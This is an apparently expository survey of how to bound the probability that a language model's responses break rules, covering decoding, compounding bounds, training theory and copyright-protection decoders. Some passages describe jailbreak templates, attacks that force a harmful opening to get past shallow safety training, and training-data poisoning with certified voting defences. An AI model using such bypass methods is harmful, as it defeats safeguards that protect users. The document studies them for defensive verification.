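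This affects any property defined as a set of finished responses. In this model, b appears in two thirds of all runs, but no text containing b ever finishes, so the probability that a finished response contains b is 0. The formula P≤0.01 [F (finished ∧ contains b)] is therefore true, while P≤0.01 [F contains b] is false.

A model can give the end-of-sequence token a positive probability at every step and still have some probability of never stopping. In another example from Du and colleagues, the probability of stopping starts at 0.5, drops to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05 over the next three steps, and keeps shrinking exponentially. The probabilities of all finite responses add up to only about 0.70.

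A language model is tight if its text ends with probability 1. Du and colleagues show that this holds if and only if the probability of stopping at each step, given that the text hasn't stopped before, equals 1 at some step or adds up to infinity over all steps. If these probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite and the model is tight. But the chance that the text is still running after n steps is 1/(n + 1), so about one response in a thousand would be longer than 1,000 tokens.

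They also prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. The vectors inside such a network stay bounded however long the text grows, so its logits are bounded too. The softmax then keeps the probability of stopping above some positive constant c at every step, so the chance that the text continues past n tokens is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

The theorem gives no useful limit on length, because c can be tiny. If c is one in a million, the bound still allows a 37 per cent chance that the text has not ended after a million tokens. The proof also assumes that every token has a positive probability, but many decoders give some tokens zero probability.

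### How the decoder can prevent stopping

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, study "incomplete" decoders, which consider only some of the vocabulary at each step. Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p are all incomplete unless they are set to keep every token. The paper proves that a model can stop with probability 1 when sampled without truncation but run forever with probability 1 under an incomplete decoder. The proof constructs a network that always ranks the end-of-sequence token last. That token's probability is positive at every step, so ordinary sampling eventually draws it, but any decoder that drops the lowest-ranked token never does.

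A small change to the two-token model of Du and colleagues has a similar effect. After a b, let the next token be another b with probability 0.9, and let the text end with probability 0.1. This makes the model tight. The decoder then decides whether the text ends:

| Decoder | Tokens available after a | Tokens available after b | Probability that the text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | a, b, end | b, end | 1 |
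| Greedy | a | b | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | a, b | b | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | a, b | b, end | 1 |

Du and colleagues point out that greedy decoding has this problem. The top-p row shows that random sampling doesn't solve it if truncation keeps removing the same token.

Welleck and colleagues propose always keeping the end-of-sequence token among the candidates. Its probability is then at least as high as in the original distribution, so if the network keeps it above a positive constant, the decoder does too. With this change, top-p sampling in the table would again stop with probability 1.

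They also measured how often trained models fail to stop. They gave small recurrent networks the first ten tokens of passages from Wikipedia and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. Greedy decoding reached that length for 12 per cent of passages with one type of network and 1.5 per cent with another. Sampling without truncation never reached it. For GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, 38 per cent of greedy continuations reached a cap of 500 tokens. No experiment can observe an infinite text, so these figures only suggest non-termination, and the lower cap makes the GPT-2 figure weaker evidence.

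Newer models still loop, including reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces) appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, 30 per cent of responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B looped, compared with 4 per cent from QwQ-32B, the larger model that provided its training examples. Raising the temperature mostly removed the loops, but the smaller model's responses were still much longer than the larger one's. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it covers, both open and closed.

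### What a length cap changes

Capping responses at L tokens makes every response finite and ensures that the response probabilities sum to one. Nazeri and colleagues pad shorter responses with an empty symbol, so the sum runs over sequences of exactly L positions.

The cap turns unfinished responses into truncated ones, which the oracle also has to label. In the version of the two-token model that runs forever after a b, about two thirds of the responses would stop in the middle of a string of b's under a cap of 500 tokens. The share can also be large in practice. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports 48 runs of a 26-billion-parameter model on prompts that tend to cause loops. Only 14 runs ended on their own. When the token budget ran out, the model was repeating itself in 17 runs and still correcting its own work in the other 17.

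Truncation can cause a response to violate one requirement but satisfy another. A JSON object cut off by the length limit doesn't parse, so it always counts as a violation. An answer to a dangerous request may contain nothing harmful because the limit cut it off before the harmful part.

For a safety property, the violation probability cannot fall as the token cap rises, if the decoder is otherwise unchanged. An upper bound for 500 tokens therefore covers 100 tokens, but not 501. For a property like valid JSON, a higher cap can reduce the violation probability, since more responses have room to finish.

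### What a specification has to fix

A statement such as "this model produces harmful text with probability at most 0.01" is true or false only after its author has made five choices.

1. **The prompts.** The statement can cover one prompt, an average over a distribution of prompts, or every prompt in a set. These can differ enormously. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a violation with probability 0.9 and the others never do, the average is 0.00009 and the worst case is 0.9.
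2. **The decoder.** This includes the temperature, the truncation rules, their order, and any other change to the probabilities.
3. **The length cap.** The specification also has to state how the oracle treats a truncated response.
4. **The oracle.** It has to be a fixed procedure, and the specification has to state whether it reads every prefix or only finished responses.
5. **Hidden reasoning.** If the model writes reasoning that users don't see, the response can mean the reasoning and the answer together, or the answer alone.

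The choice of prompts can change which model looks safer. Kapoor and colleagues found a much higher probability of harmful text for Mistral-7B-Instruct than for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on plain harmful requests. They then put each request into 18 known jailbreak templates (texts designed to get around a model's refusals) and took the highest total probability of harmful text across the templates, which was 0.782 for Mistral and 0.907 for Qwen.

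The decoder matters just as much. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt from one model and found no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

Leaving hidden reasoning out of the response makes the probability harder to compute. The same answer can follow many different reasoning texts, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning).

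Suppose the first token of the two-token model is hidden reasoning and the second is the answer. The probability of the answer X is then the sum over the hidden tokens A and B, 0.009 + 0.090 = 0.099. Multiplying next-token probabilities along one path gives only one of these two terms. For a real model, the sum covers every possible reasoning text up to the cap. It also matters whether the oracle's input includes the reasoning, because harmful instructions could appear there and not in the answer.

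Changing the decoder can change whether a specification is true, even when the network, prompt, cap and oracle stay the same. In the two-token model, for example, the specification P≤0.05 [F contains X] requires that X appear with probability at most 0.05. When sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, X appears with probability 0.099, so the specification is false. Top-p at 0.9 always produces AY, so the specification is true.

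## Adding up per-token bounds over a whole response

Suppose a verifier has proved that, after any text the model could have written so far, the next token breaks a rule with probability at most ε. A short calculation then bounds the probability that any token in the response breaks the rule, without assuming anything about how the tokens depend on each other. The per-token limit is hard to achieve, however, because it has to hold after every possible prefix.

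### The compounding bound

For a fixed prompt, decoder and safety property in the formal sense, suppose that after every violation-free prefix, the next token causes a violation with probability at most ε. Then the probability of a violation within T tokens is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

The proof is by induction on the number of tokens left. Let q(n) be the highest probability, over all violation-free prefixes, of a violation within the next n tokens.

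1. With no tokens left, q(0) = 0, which equals 1 − (1 − ε)^0.
2. Suppose that q(n) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Take any violation-free prefix, and let v be the probability that the next token causes a violation. By assumption, v ≤ ε.
3. With probability 1 − v there is no violation yet, and the n tokens after that bring one with probability at most q(n).
4. The probability of a violation within n + 1 tokens is therefore at most v + (1 − v) × q(n). This is at most 1 − (1 − v)(1 − ε)^n, which is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1).

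A response that ends early can't violate the rule later, so the same limit covers it.

The probability of at least one violation in T steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, even if the steps are not independent. Later tokens can depend on earlier ones in any way, because ε bounds the violation probability at each step after every possible history. If only ε is known, no smaller bound is possible, because a model whose per-step violation probability is exactly ε after every violation-free prefix reaches this one.

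The simpler expression Tε is always at least as large as 1 − (1 − ε)^T, so it is a valid bound too. It is usually called the union bound. The two are almost equal while Tε is small:

| Per-step limit ε | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.63 | 0.99995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

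With ε = 0.0001, a 1,000-token response breaks the rule with probability at most about 0.095 (the union bound gives 0.1). Lowering this bound to one in a million requires a per-step limit of about one in a billion.

That is a demanding target for a verifier that bounds logits. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so it would be enough to prove that the unwanted token's logit is always at least 20.7 below the top token's. If the proved gap is 3 units smaller, the certified probability bounds for each step and for the whole response are both about 20 times higher.

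### How likely one exact response is

Lower bounds multiply in the same way. If every token of an n-token response has probability at least p given the tokens before it, the whole response has probability at least p^n. If the most likely token has probability 0.99 at each of 500 steps, the model produces the response made of those tokens with probability 0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, or about once in 150 samples. For that response to appear half the time, each token would need a probability of about 0.9986.

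A model can give one exact text a low probability and still usually succeed, because most of the alternatives may be just as good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an output as a success if it lies within a chosen distance of a reference answer. For code, the distance can be the number of failed tests, so a program with different variable names can still succeed.

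### The price of covering every prefix

In the two-token model, X has probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so a single ε that covers every prefix must be at least 0.9. With ε = 0.9, the compounding bound for two tokens is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. Using a separate limit for each position (0 for the first token, which is never X, and 0.9 for the second) lowers the bound to 0.9. The true violation probability is 0.099.

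The gap arises because the model writes B only a tenth of the time, which a worst-case limit doesn't account for. The limit would still be 0.9 if the model wrote B once in a million responses. Averaging the probability that the next token causes a violation over the prefixes that the model samples, and counting prefixes that already contain a violation as zero, removes the gap. The sum of these averages over all positions is the exact violation probability. But computing them requires the probability of reaching each prefix, which a verifier that checks single forward passes doesn't provide.

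A compromise is to set aside the risky prefixes:

violation probability ≤ P(the model ever reaches a risky prefix) + T × (the highest per-step violation probability at the other prefixes).

If B is the only risky prefix, this gives 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, since only the second step can cause a violation. This is close to the true value, but it relies on knowing that the model reaches B with probability 0.1. For a real model, never reaching a risky prefix is itself a property of the whole response, so its probability has to be bounded first.

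### Why ordinary text gives the wrong average

Developers can easily measure a model on existing text by giving it each prefix of a human-written document and recording its probabilities for the next token. Most pre-training uses the same method, which is called teacher forcing because the model always continues from the correct text and never from its own. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, stress the difference between this and generation, where the model reads its own earlier output.

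If all the human-written text for the two-token model starts with A, the measured violation probability is 0.01, about a tenth of the true value, because the test never includes B.

The effect can be much larger when mistakes lead to more mistakes. Take a model that errs with probability 0.001 per token after correct text, but gets every token wrong once it has made an error. On 100 tokens of human-written text, it makes 0.1 errors on average. When it generates 100 tokens itself, it makes about 4.9, and the number grows roughly with the square of the length. Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, have long known about this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reviews the classical analysis and cites a 2010 proof that its quadratic growth can occur.

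Language models show signs of the same problem. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that two models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they generated the whole number, but were more accurate and more confident when given the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a model may detect an error in its own output and then continue as if its task were to produce more wrong text.

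Measurements on existing text are enough when only one response is correct. Every error-free prefix is then a prefix of that response, so a test along the correct text covers all the prefixes that the compounding bound needs. But when many responses are acceptable, the model can write an acceptable prefix that no test document contains.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

Proofs about poisoning attacks, in which someone adds or changes training examples to alter the model's behaviour, have the same difficulty. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) builds on a defence that splits the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every token.

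Changing one example affects one shard and so changes at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning token to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, k changed examples can't alter the token. With 20 models and a vote of 15 to 4, the lead is 11, so five changed examples can't alter the token.

This argument assumes that the models vote on the same prefix as before. If the attacker can change an earlier token, the later votes follow a different prefix, and their certificates no longer apply. Ghitu and Wicker fix this by taking the smallest budget over all positions. Suppose the first three tokens tolerate 5, 3 and 8 changed examples. Three changes can't alter the first token, so the second vote has the original prefix. They can't alter the second token either, so the third vote also has the original prefix, and its token stays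 the same. All three tokens are therefore safe against three changes.

The smallest budget at any position sets the limit for the whole response, because one set of changed examples acts on every position at once. The budgets are therefore not summed as probabilities are. A longer response can lower this limit but can't raise it.

The researchers certify two properties. With stability, the attacker can't change any token. With validity, the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful text. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on data about which of two answers people prefer, using 20 shards, and measured how many tokens they could certify on average:

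| Guarantee | One changed example | Nine changed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stability, simple vote | 5.8 to 6.3 tokens | 0.25 to 0.5 tokens |
| Stability, vote with a run-off | 8.0 to 8.3 tokens | 0.8 to 1.3 tokens |
| Validity | 20.5 to 25.4 tokens | 8.2 to 9.2 tokens |

Even when only one example changes, the stability guarantee usually covers less than a sentence. The validity guarantee covers longer text because it rules out less. Each certificate applies to one exact unsafe text, and a reworded version would need its own.

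Certifying 100 prompts together kept the validity figure above 21 tokens at nine changed examples, because the attacker has to spread the same budget over all of them. But that certificate guarantees that a share of the prompts are safe without identifying which ones.

For short outputs the results are much stronger. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools, each copy on 100 examples. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The theoretical maximum with 500 models voting is 250. The ensemble picked the correct tool 67 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. It took 150 seconds per answer on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last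 three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median bound to 163.

These certificates treat the trained model as a fixed function that returns one response to each prompt. The voting models in the 20-shard tests sampled their tokens at a low temperature, so the certificates apply to the votes drawn in those tests and don't bound the probability of a harmful response over many samples.

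### Must errors grow exponentially with length?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models that generate one token at a time are doomed. If each token has probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. His slides include the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

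Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the snowballing argument and trace earlier versions to work on imitation learning. If each token has an error probability of 0.01, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 0.87. In their formal version, there is a single correct response, and the model errs with probability close to ε at each step where the text so far is correct.

The formula is the compounding bound with the inequality reversed. An upper limit of ε on the error probability at each step only limits how common errors can be. Showing that errors must accumulate requires the error probability to stay above some fixed positive e after every prefix that is still correct, though errors at different steps need not be independent. If the error probability is 0.01 for each of the first ten tokens and 0.00001 afterwards, a response of 1,000 tokens contains an error with probability about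 0.10. If it is 0.01 at every token, an error is almost certain.

Softmax probabilities are never zero, so many rules probably have a lower limit above zero, but that limit can be too small to matter at any realistic response length.

The argument also assumes that errors are final, meaning that no continuation can repair them. But if a model writes a wrong intermediate result and then corrects it, the finished answer can still be right. Suppose a model makes an error with probability 0.01 per token and, while in error, recovers with probability 0.2 per token. In a long response, it is in error about 5 per cent of the time, regardless of length. LeCun's formula, which allows no recovery, gives a probability of 0.0066 that the model is still correct after 500 tokens.

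Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet these two conditions, especially systems that check their work as they go. Violations of safety properties are final by definition, so later corrections can't undo them.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites evidence that when a model reasons step by step, the error rate falls at some points in the sequence, which doesn't fit a constant e. It also argues that if errors compounded uniformly, taking the most common answer from many samples wouldn't improve accuracy. This second argument is weaker, because if a fifth of the samples are correct and the wrong ones are scattered over hundreds of different answers, the most common answer is still correct.

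Bachmann and Nagarajan raise a different objection, which is that training itself can fail. The snowballing argument assumes that the model predicts each token well when it continues from correct text, in which case a program that checks for errors and backtracks might correct its mistakes. In their task, the model is given a graph with several paths leading from a start node and must write out the one that reaches a given goal. After the first step, each node can be found by looking up a single edge from the previous one. The first step requires finding the right path in advance, and neither of the two architectures they tested learned to do it. A model that guesses among five paths succeeds a fifth of the time whether the path has 5 steps or 50, because nearly all of the risk lies in one token.

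### What training theory implies about length

A model's per-token error depends on its training data, and Foster and colleagues use this to prove a bound that does not grow with the length of the response. They study training with the logarithmic loss, the standard objective for language models, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the actual next token.

The bound uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The probability of any set of responses, including the violating ones, differs between the two distributions by at most this distance. Suppose training uses n sequences from some source to pick the best of M candidate models, one of which matches the source exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the trained model and the source is at most 2 × ln(M/δ) / n.

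This formula doesn't depend on sequence length. With a million candidates, 100,000 sequences and δ = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.019, so the trained model's violation probability, averaged over prompts, exceeds the source's by at most 0.019, whether responses have 10 tokens or 10,000. This is consistent with the compounding bound, because a limit on the error of the whole sequence leaves less room for error at each token as sequences get longer.

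The proof is clearest when the source always gives the same response to the same prompt. The trained model's response matches the source's until their first disagreement, so the probability of any disagreement is the same whether the comparison follows the source's response or the model's. An error measured over whole sequences of ordinary text therefore carries over to the model's own text, but an average over single tokens does not.

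For real models, the formula requires a discouraging amount of training data. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(112 billion) possible settings. If each counts as a candidate, the formula requires about 400 trillion training sequences to bring the distance down to 0.02. More careful ways of counting candidates would lower this figure, but the result would still depend on the assumption that some candidate matches the source exactly.

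Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate expert networks. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert didn't get worse as episodes grew longer. It did get worse in a text task that required closing brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert, which has to be a more complex network to handle longer sequences.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the candidates include the source. This is more realistic because no network of limited size can represent all the text on the internet exactly. They construct cases in which the best candidate is at squared distance ε² from the source, but training with the logarithmic loss picks one at squared distance about Hε², up to the maximum possible distance, where H is the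 length of the response. This matches the early part of LeCun's curve, where the chance of an error grows roughly in proportion to length.

Part of this amplification is avoidable in principle. Another estimator, which compares the probabilities the candidates give to whole sequences, keeps the factor constant at any length, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can be off by a factor proportional to H. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of this relies on an example in which the best candidate's error is 2^(−H), so even H times that error is negligible. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor close to constant for a simplified class of language models with fixed features.

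Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, attribute the factor of H to the choice of distance. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over text from the source, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The KL divergence for a whole sequence is exactly the sum of its values for the individual tokens. Under this measure, the trained model's error is at most slightly more than a constant times the best candidate's, with the same constant at any length, plus a term that grows with length but shrinks with more data.

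The two results are compatible. The factor in the KL result doesn't grow with H, but the best candidate's error is a sum over H tokens, so it still grows with length if that candidate is slightly wrong at every token.

These theorems show when training can produce a model whose errors don't accumulate. They don't establish whether training on real text produces such a model, and none of them bounds the violation probability of a particular trained model on a particular prompt.

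### Uneven risk across positions

Safety training gives the clearest evidence that risk varies along a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with the base models they came from, which had no safety training. For 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer, it measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of the answer. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

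Most of the protection came from how the answer began. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases. The base model, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers forced it to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they forced the chat models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to more than 50 per cent.

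A uniform per-step bound must hold at every violation-free prefix, however unlikely, which limits what it can prove. Suppose that some violation-free prefix leads to a harmful response more than half the time within 500 tokens. By the compounding bound, ε must then be at least about 0.0014, and the bound for a 500-token response can't go below 0.5. The actual risk may be much smaller. If the model refuses with probability 0.999 and 70 per cent of the remaining responses are harmful, the violation probability is 0.0007, but a uniform bound can't go below 0.7, a thousand times as much, however precise the verifier is.

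To solve this, the limits have to depend on the text itself and not only on the position, because the risky prefix and the refusal can have the same length.

Qi and colleagues also tried to make safety training affect later tokens by using examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The two models then differed more at later positions, and the chat model often resisted attacks better. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the original pattern to a training signal that is strong for early tokens and fades for later ones.

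More recent training methods change where the effect appears. For reasoning models, *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before it decides. The divergence between its trained and untrained versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. The location of the risk therefore depends on the training method, so a per-position profile measured on one model may not fit another.

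*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response, using the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the untrained model to its probability under the trained model. Between positions 20 and 100, this averaged 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with a staged method. If these are natural logarithms, the staged method made a typical unsafe token about 8,000 times less likely than in the untrained model, while ordinary training made it about 27 times less likely.

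These averages do not limit the probability of harm. Over 81 positions, an average of 3.3 already makes one particular unsafe text about 10^116 times less likely, yet ordinarily trained models gave harmful answers more than half the time when Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens. A harmful request has a huge number of possible harmful answers, so their total probability can be high even when each one is very unlikely.

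## Bounding a response by comparison with a reference model

A per-token limit has to hold after every prefix, even those the model almost never writes. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing the served model with a reference model that they trust because they know what its training data left out. The reference model is usually weaker. If no response is more than ten times as probable under the served model as under the reference model, then no set of responses is either, however many wordings it contains. A decoder can enforce this limit by running both models during generation, so nobody has to analyse the served network to prove that the limit holds.

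### Measuring the gap between two models

For a fixed prompt, let P(y) be the probability of response y under the served model and R(y) its probability under the reference model. The log ratio ln(P(y)/R(y)) is positive if the served model favours y. Its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Two measures summarise the log ratios of all responses:

- **KL divergence**, as before, is the average log ratio, here over responses sampled from the served model: Σ P(y) × ln(P(y)/R(y)).
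- **Max-divergence** is the largest log ratio of any response.

In the two-token model, suppose the reference model differs only after B, where it writes X with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9:

| Response | Served model | Reference model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1 |
| AY | 0.891 | 0.891 | 1 |
| BX | 0.090 | 0.010 | 9 |
| BY | 0.010 | 0.090 | 1/9 |

The max-divergence is ln 9, or 2.20 nats. The KL divergence is smaller, at 0.090 × 2.20 − 0.010 × 2.20 = 0.176 nats, because the model rarely writes the responses to which the two models assign different probabilities.

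The log ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so both measures can be computed token by token. For KL divergence, this gives the chain rule, which is the sum from the previous section, with each token's value averaged over the prefixes that the served model writes. In the example, the models agree on the first token and after A. After B, the KL divergence between their next-token distributions is 1.76 nats. The served model writes B a tenth of the time, so the total is again 0.176 nats. For max-divergence, the sum of the largest per-token log ratios is an upper bound.

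A max-divergence of K nats means that P(y) ≤ e^K × R(y) for every response y. Adding up both sides over all the responses in a set E gives

P(E) ≤ e^K × R(E).

In the example, the reference model writes X with probability 0.019, so the served model does so with probability at most 9 × 0.019 = 0.171. The true probability is 0.099. For real models, the bound is useful only if K times the reference model's probability of breaking the rule is small.

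KL divergence gives a much weaker bound on rare events than max-divergence does, because it is an average over responses. Suppose the reference model breaks a rule once in a million responses. If the max-divergence is 2 nats, the served model breaks it at most 7.4 times in a million. If only the KL divergence is 2 nats, the served model could break it about 18 per cent of the time, provided it differs from the reference model only in how often it breaks the rule.

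### Near access-freeness

This kind of guarantee for generative models began in copyright. In US law, a copyright plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to it. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) formalize access by comparing the served model with safe models. For each protected work, they assume there is a safe model that never saw the work in training. A served model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its divergence from that work's safe model is at most k bits.

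With max-divergence, the served model then produces something similar to the work at most 2^k times as often as a safe model that never saw it. The safe model would reproduce a long passage only by accident, with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the passage gets longer. If a prompt contains the passage and asks for a copy, however, both models would comply. The definition allows this, which is reasonable because the user supplied the text.

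Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves and train one model on each, because training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much compute. If each work appears in only one half, one of the two models was not trained on it. The served model gives each response the smaller of the probabilities that the two models assign to it, rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one.

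Suppose each model writes a memorised text from its own half of the data with probability 0.5, and otherwise the two behave identically. Each memorised text has probability zero under one of the models, so the smaller of its two probabilities is zero and the served model never writes it. Rescaling doubles the probability of everything else, so the divergence is one bit. In general, the rescaling factor is 1/(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for the same set of responses.

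The rescaling needs a sum over all possible responses, which is impractical for long text. The second algorithm instead samples a whole response from any model, even one trained on all the data. It accepts the response only if the log ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under each safe model is at most k bits, and otherwise samples again. If a fraction ν of attempts succeeds, the resulting model is near access-free with a budget of k + log₂(1/ν) bits. Setting k so that half the attempts succeed gives a budget of k + 1 bits.

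The guarantee assumes that no copies of the work remain elsewhere in the data. Removing duplicates helps, but a novel that hundreds of web pages quote is hard to confine to one half of the data. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) also proves that a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying. The definition limits each response separately, so it does not limit what a user can extract over many prompts. With a budget of 35 nats per response, for instance, a passage with a probability of e^(−160) under the safe model is well protected in a single response. But a user who asks for it in five pieces of 32 nats each could get the whole passage, because each piece fits within the budget.

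### Anchored decoding

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, enforce a KL budget during generation. They use a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and a stronger, risky model whose training data may include protected works. The ideal decoder would stay as close as possible to the risky model while keeping the KL divergence from the safe model, over whole responses, at or below K nats. Finding it would mean searching over every possible response, so the method gives each token its own allowance:

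1. Run both models on the current prefix.
2. Work out the allowance for this token. It is k nats for every token so far, including this one, minus what the earlier tokens have spent.
3. If the risky model's next-token distribution is within this allowance, use it unchanged. Otherwise, mix the two distributions by multiplying powers of their probabilities, safe^w × risky^(1−w), and rescaling. A numerical search finds the weight w that spends exactly the allowance.
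4. Sample a token from the result and record the KL divergence between the distribution used and the safe model's.

Suppose the risky model has memorised a passage and gives the next word of it probability 0.98, while the safe model gives it 0.02. Copying the risky model here would produce a KL divergence of 3.74 nats from the safe model. With an allowance of 0.5 nats, the weight on the safe model is about 0.62, and the memorised word gets probability 0.27. With an allowance of 3 nats, it gets 0.87.

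Unused allowance carries over. If k = 0.5 and the first ten tokens use 0.1 nats each, the eleventh has an allowance of 5.5 − 1.0 = 4.5 nats, enough to use the risky model's distribution unchanged. This helps in ordinary text, where the two models mostly agree but occasionally differ a lot. It also lets a memorised word through after an opening that used little of the allowance.

To reduce that risk, He and colleagues start some responses with a debt calculated from the prompt. For each token of the prompt, they take the log ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's, and the debt is the average of the five largest. A prompt that quotes the opening of a famous novel tends to have a high debt, because the risky model was trained on the text and the safe model wasn't. With k = 0.5 and a debt of 4 nats, the first eight tokens have no allowance and come from the safe model alone.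 The researchers found that copying usually starts early in a response, so caution matters most for these tokens.

After t tokens, the per-token KL divergences from the safe model add up to at most kt nats. By the chain rule, the distribution over responses of up to T tokens therefore has a KL divergence of at most K = kT from the safe model's. This bound holds for every prompt, whatever the risky model's weights. It assumes the decoder samples from exactly the mixed distribution. Lowering the temperature after mixing, for example, would change the divergence without changing the recorded total.

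He and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model they trained themselves, as the safe one. To measure copying, they prompted the models with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and scored the overlap between the output and the real text on six metrics. They then looked for settings that closed at least 75 per cent of the gap in copying between the two models. This table gives the most useful such setting for two methods, with the safe model alone for comparison.

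| Method | Share of factual claims supported by web searches | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, the best competing method | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Anchored decoding ran about 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone. A second version works on bytes instead of tokens, so it can combine models with different vocabularies. It gave the most useful results at this level of protection for the other five pairs of models too.

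These measurements cover particular books and prompts, and they don't follow from the theorem. The researchers state that the guarantee isn't a legal finding of non-infringement and that its practical meaning depends on the safe model being free of copyrighted text.

### How much a budget excludes

The theorem limits divergence, but a user of the guarantee wants to know how likely a particular passage is. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) works this out using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a text's probability under the reference model. A text with probability e^(−S) has a surprisal of S nats.

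Once the budget K reaches the text's surprisal S, no bound below 1 on the text's probability holds for every model within the budget. A model could ignore the prompt and always write the text. Its log ratio to the reference model would be ln(1/e^(−S)) = S for the only response it gives, so its KL divergence and max-divergence would both be S, which is within the budget whenever K ≥ S. The choice between KL and max-divergence affects how strong the bound is when K < S, but the threshold is S for both.

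Vijayavallabh tested this on 758 passages from protected books, using TinyComma as the reference model. The median surprisal of a 50-token window, given the true text before it, was 159.8 nats, or about 3.2 per token. With responses of up to 200 tokens, the certificates for one window are:

| Allowance per token | Budget for the response | Average measured spending | Highest probability of the window that the budget allows |
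|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 100 nats | 78.5 nats | 0.63 |
| 3 nats | 600 nats | 165.0 nats | 1 |
| 10 nats | 2,000 nats | 171.3 nats | 1 |

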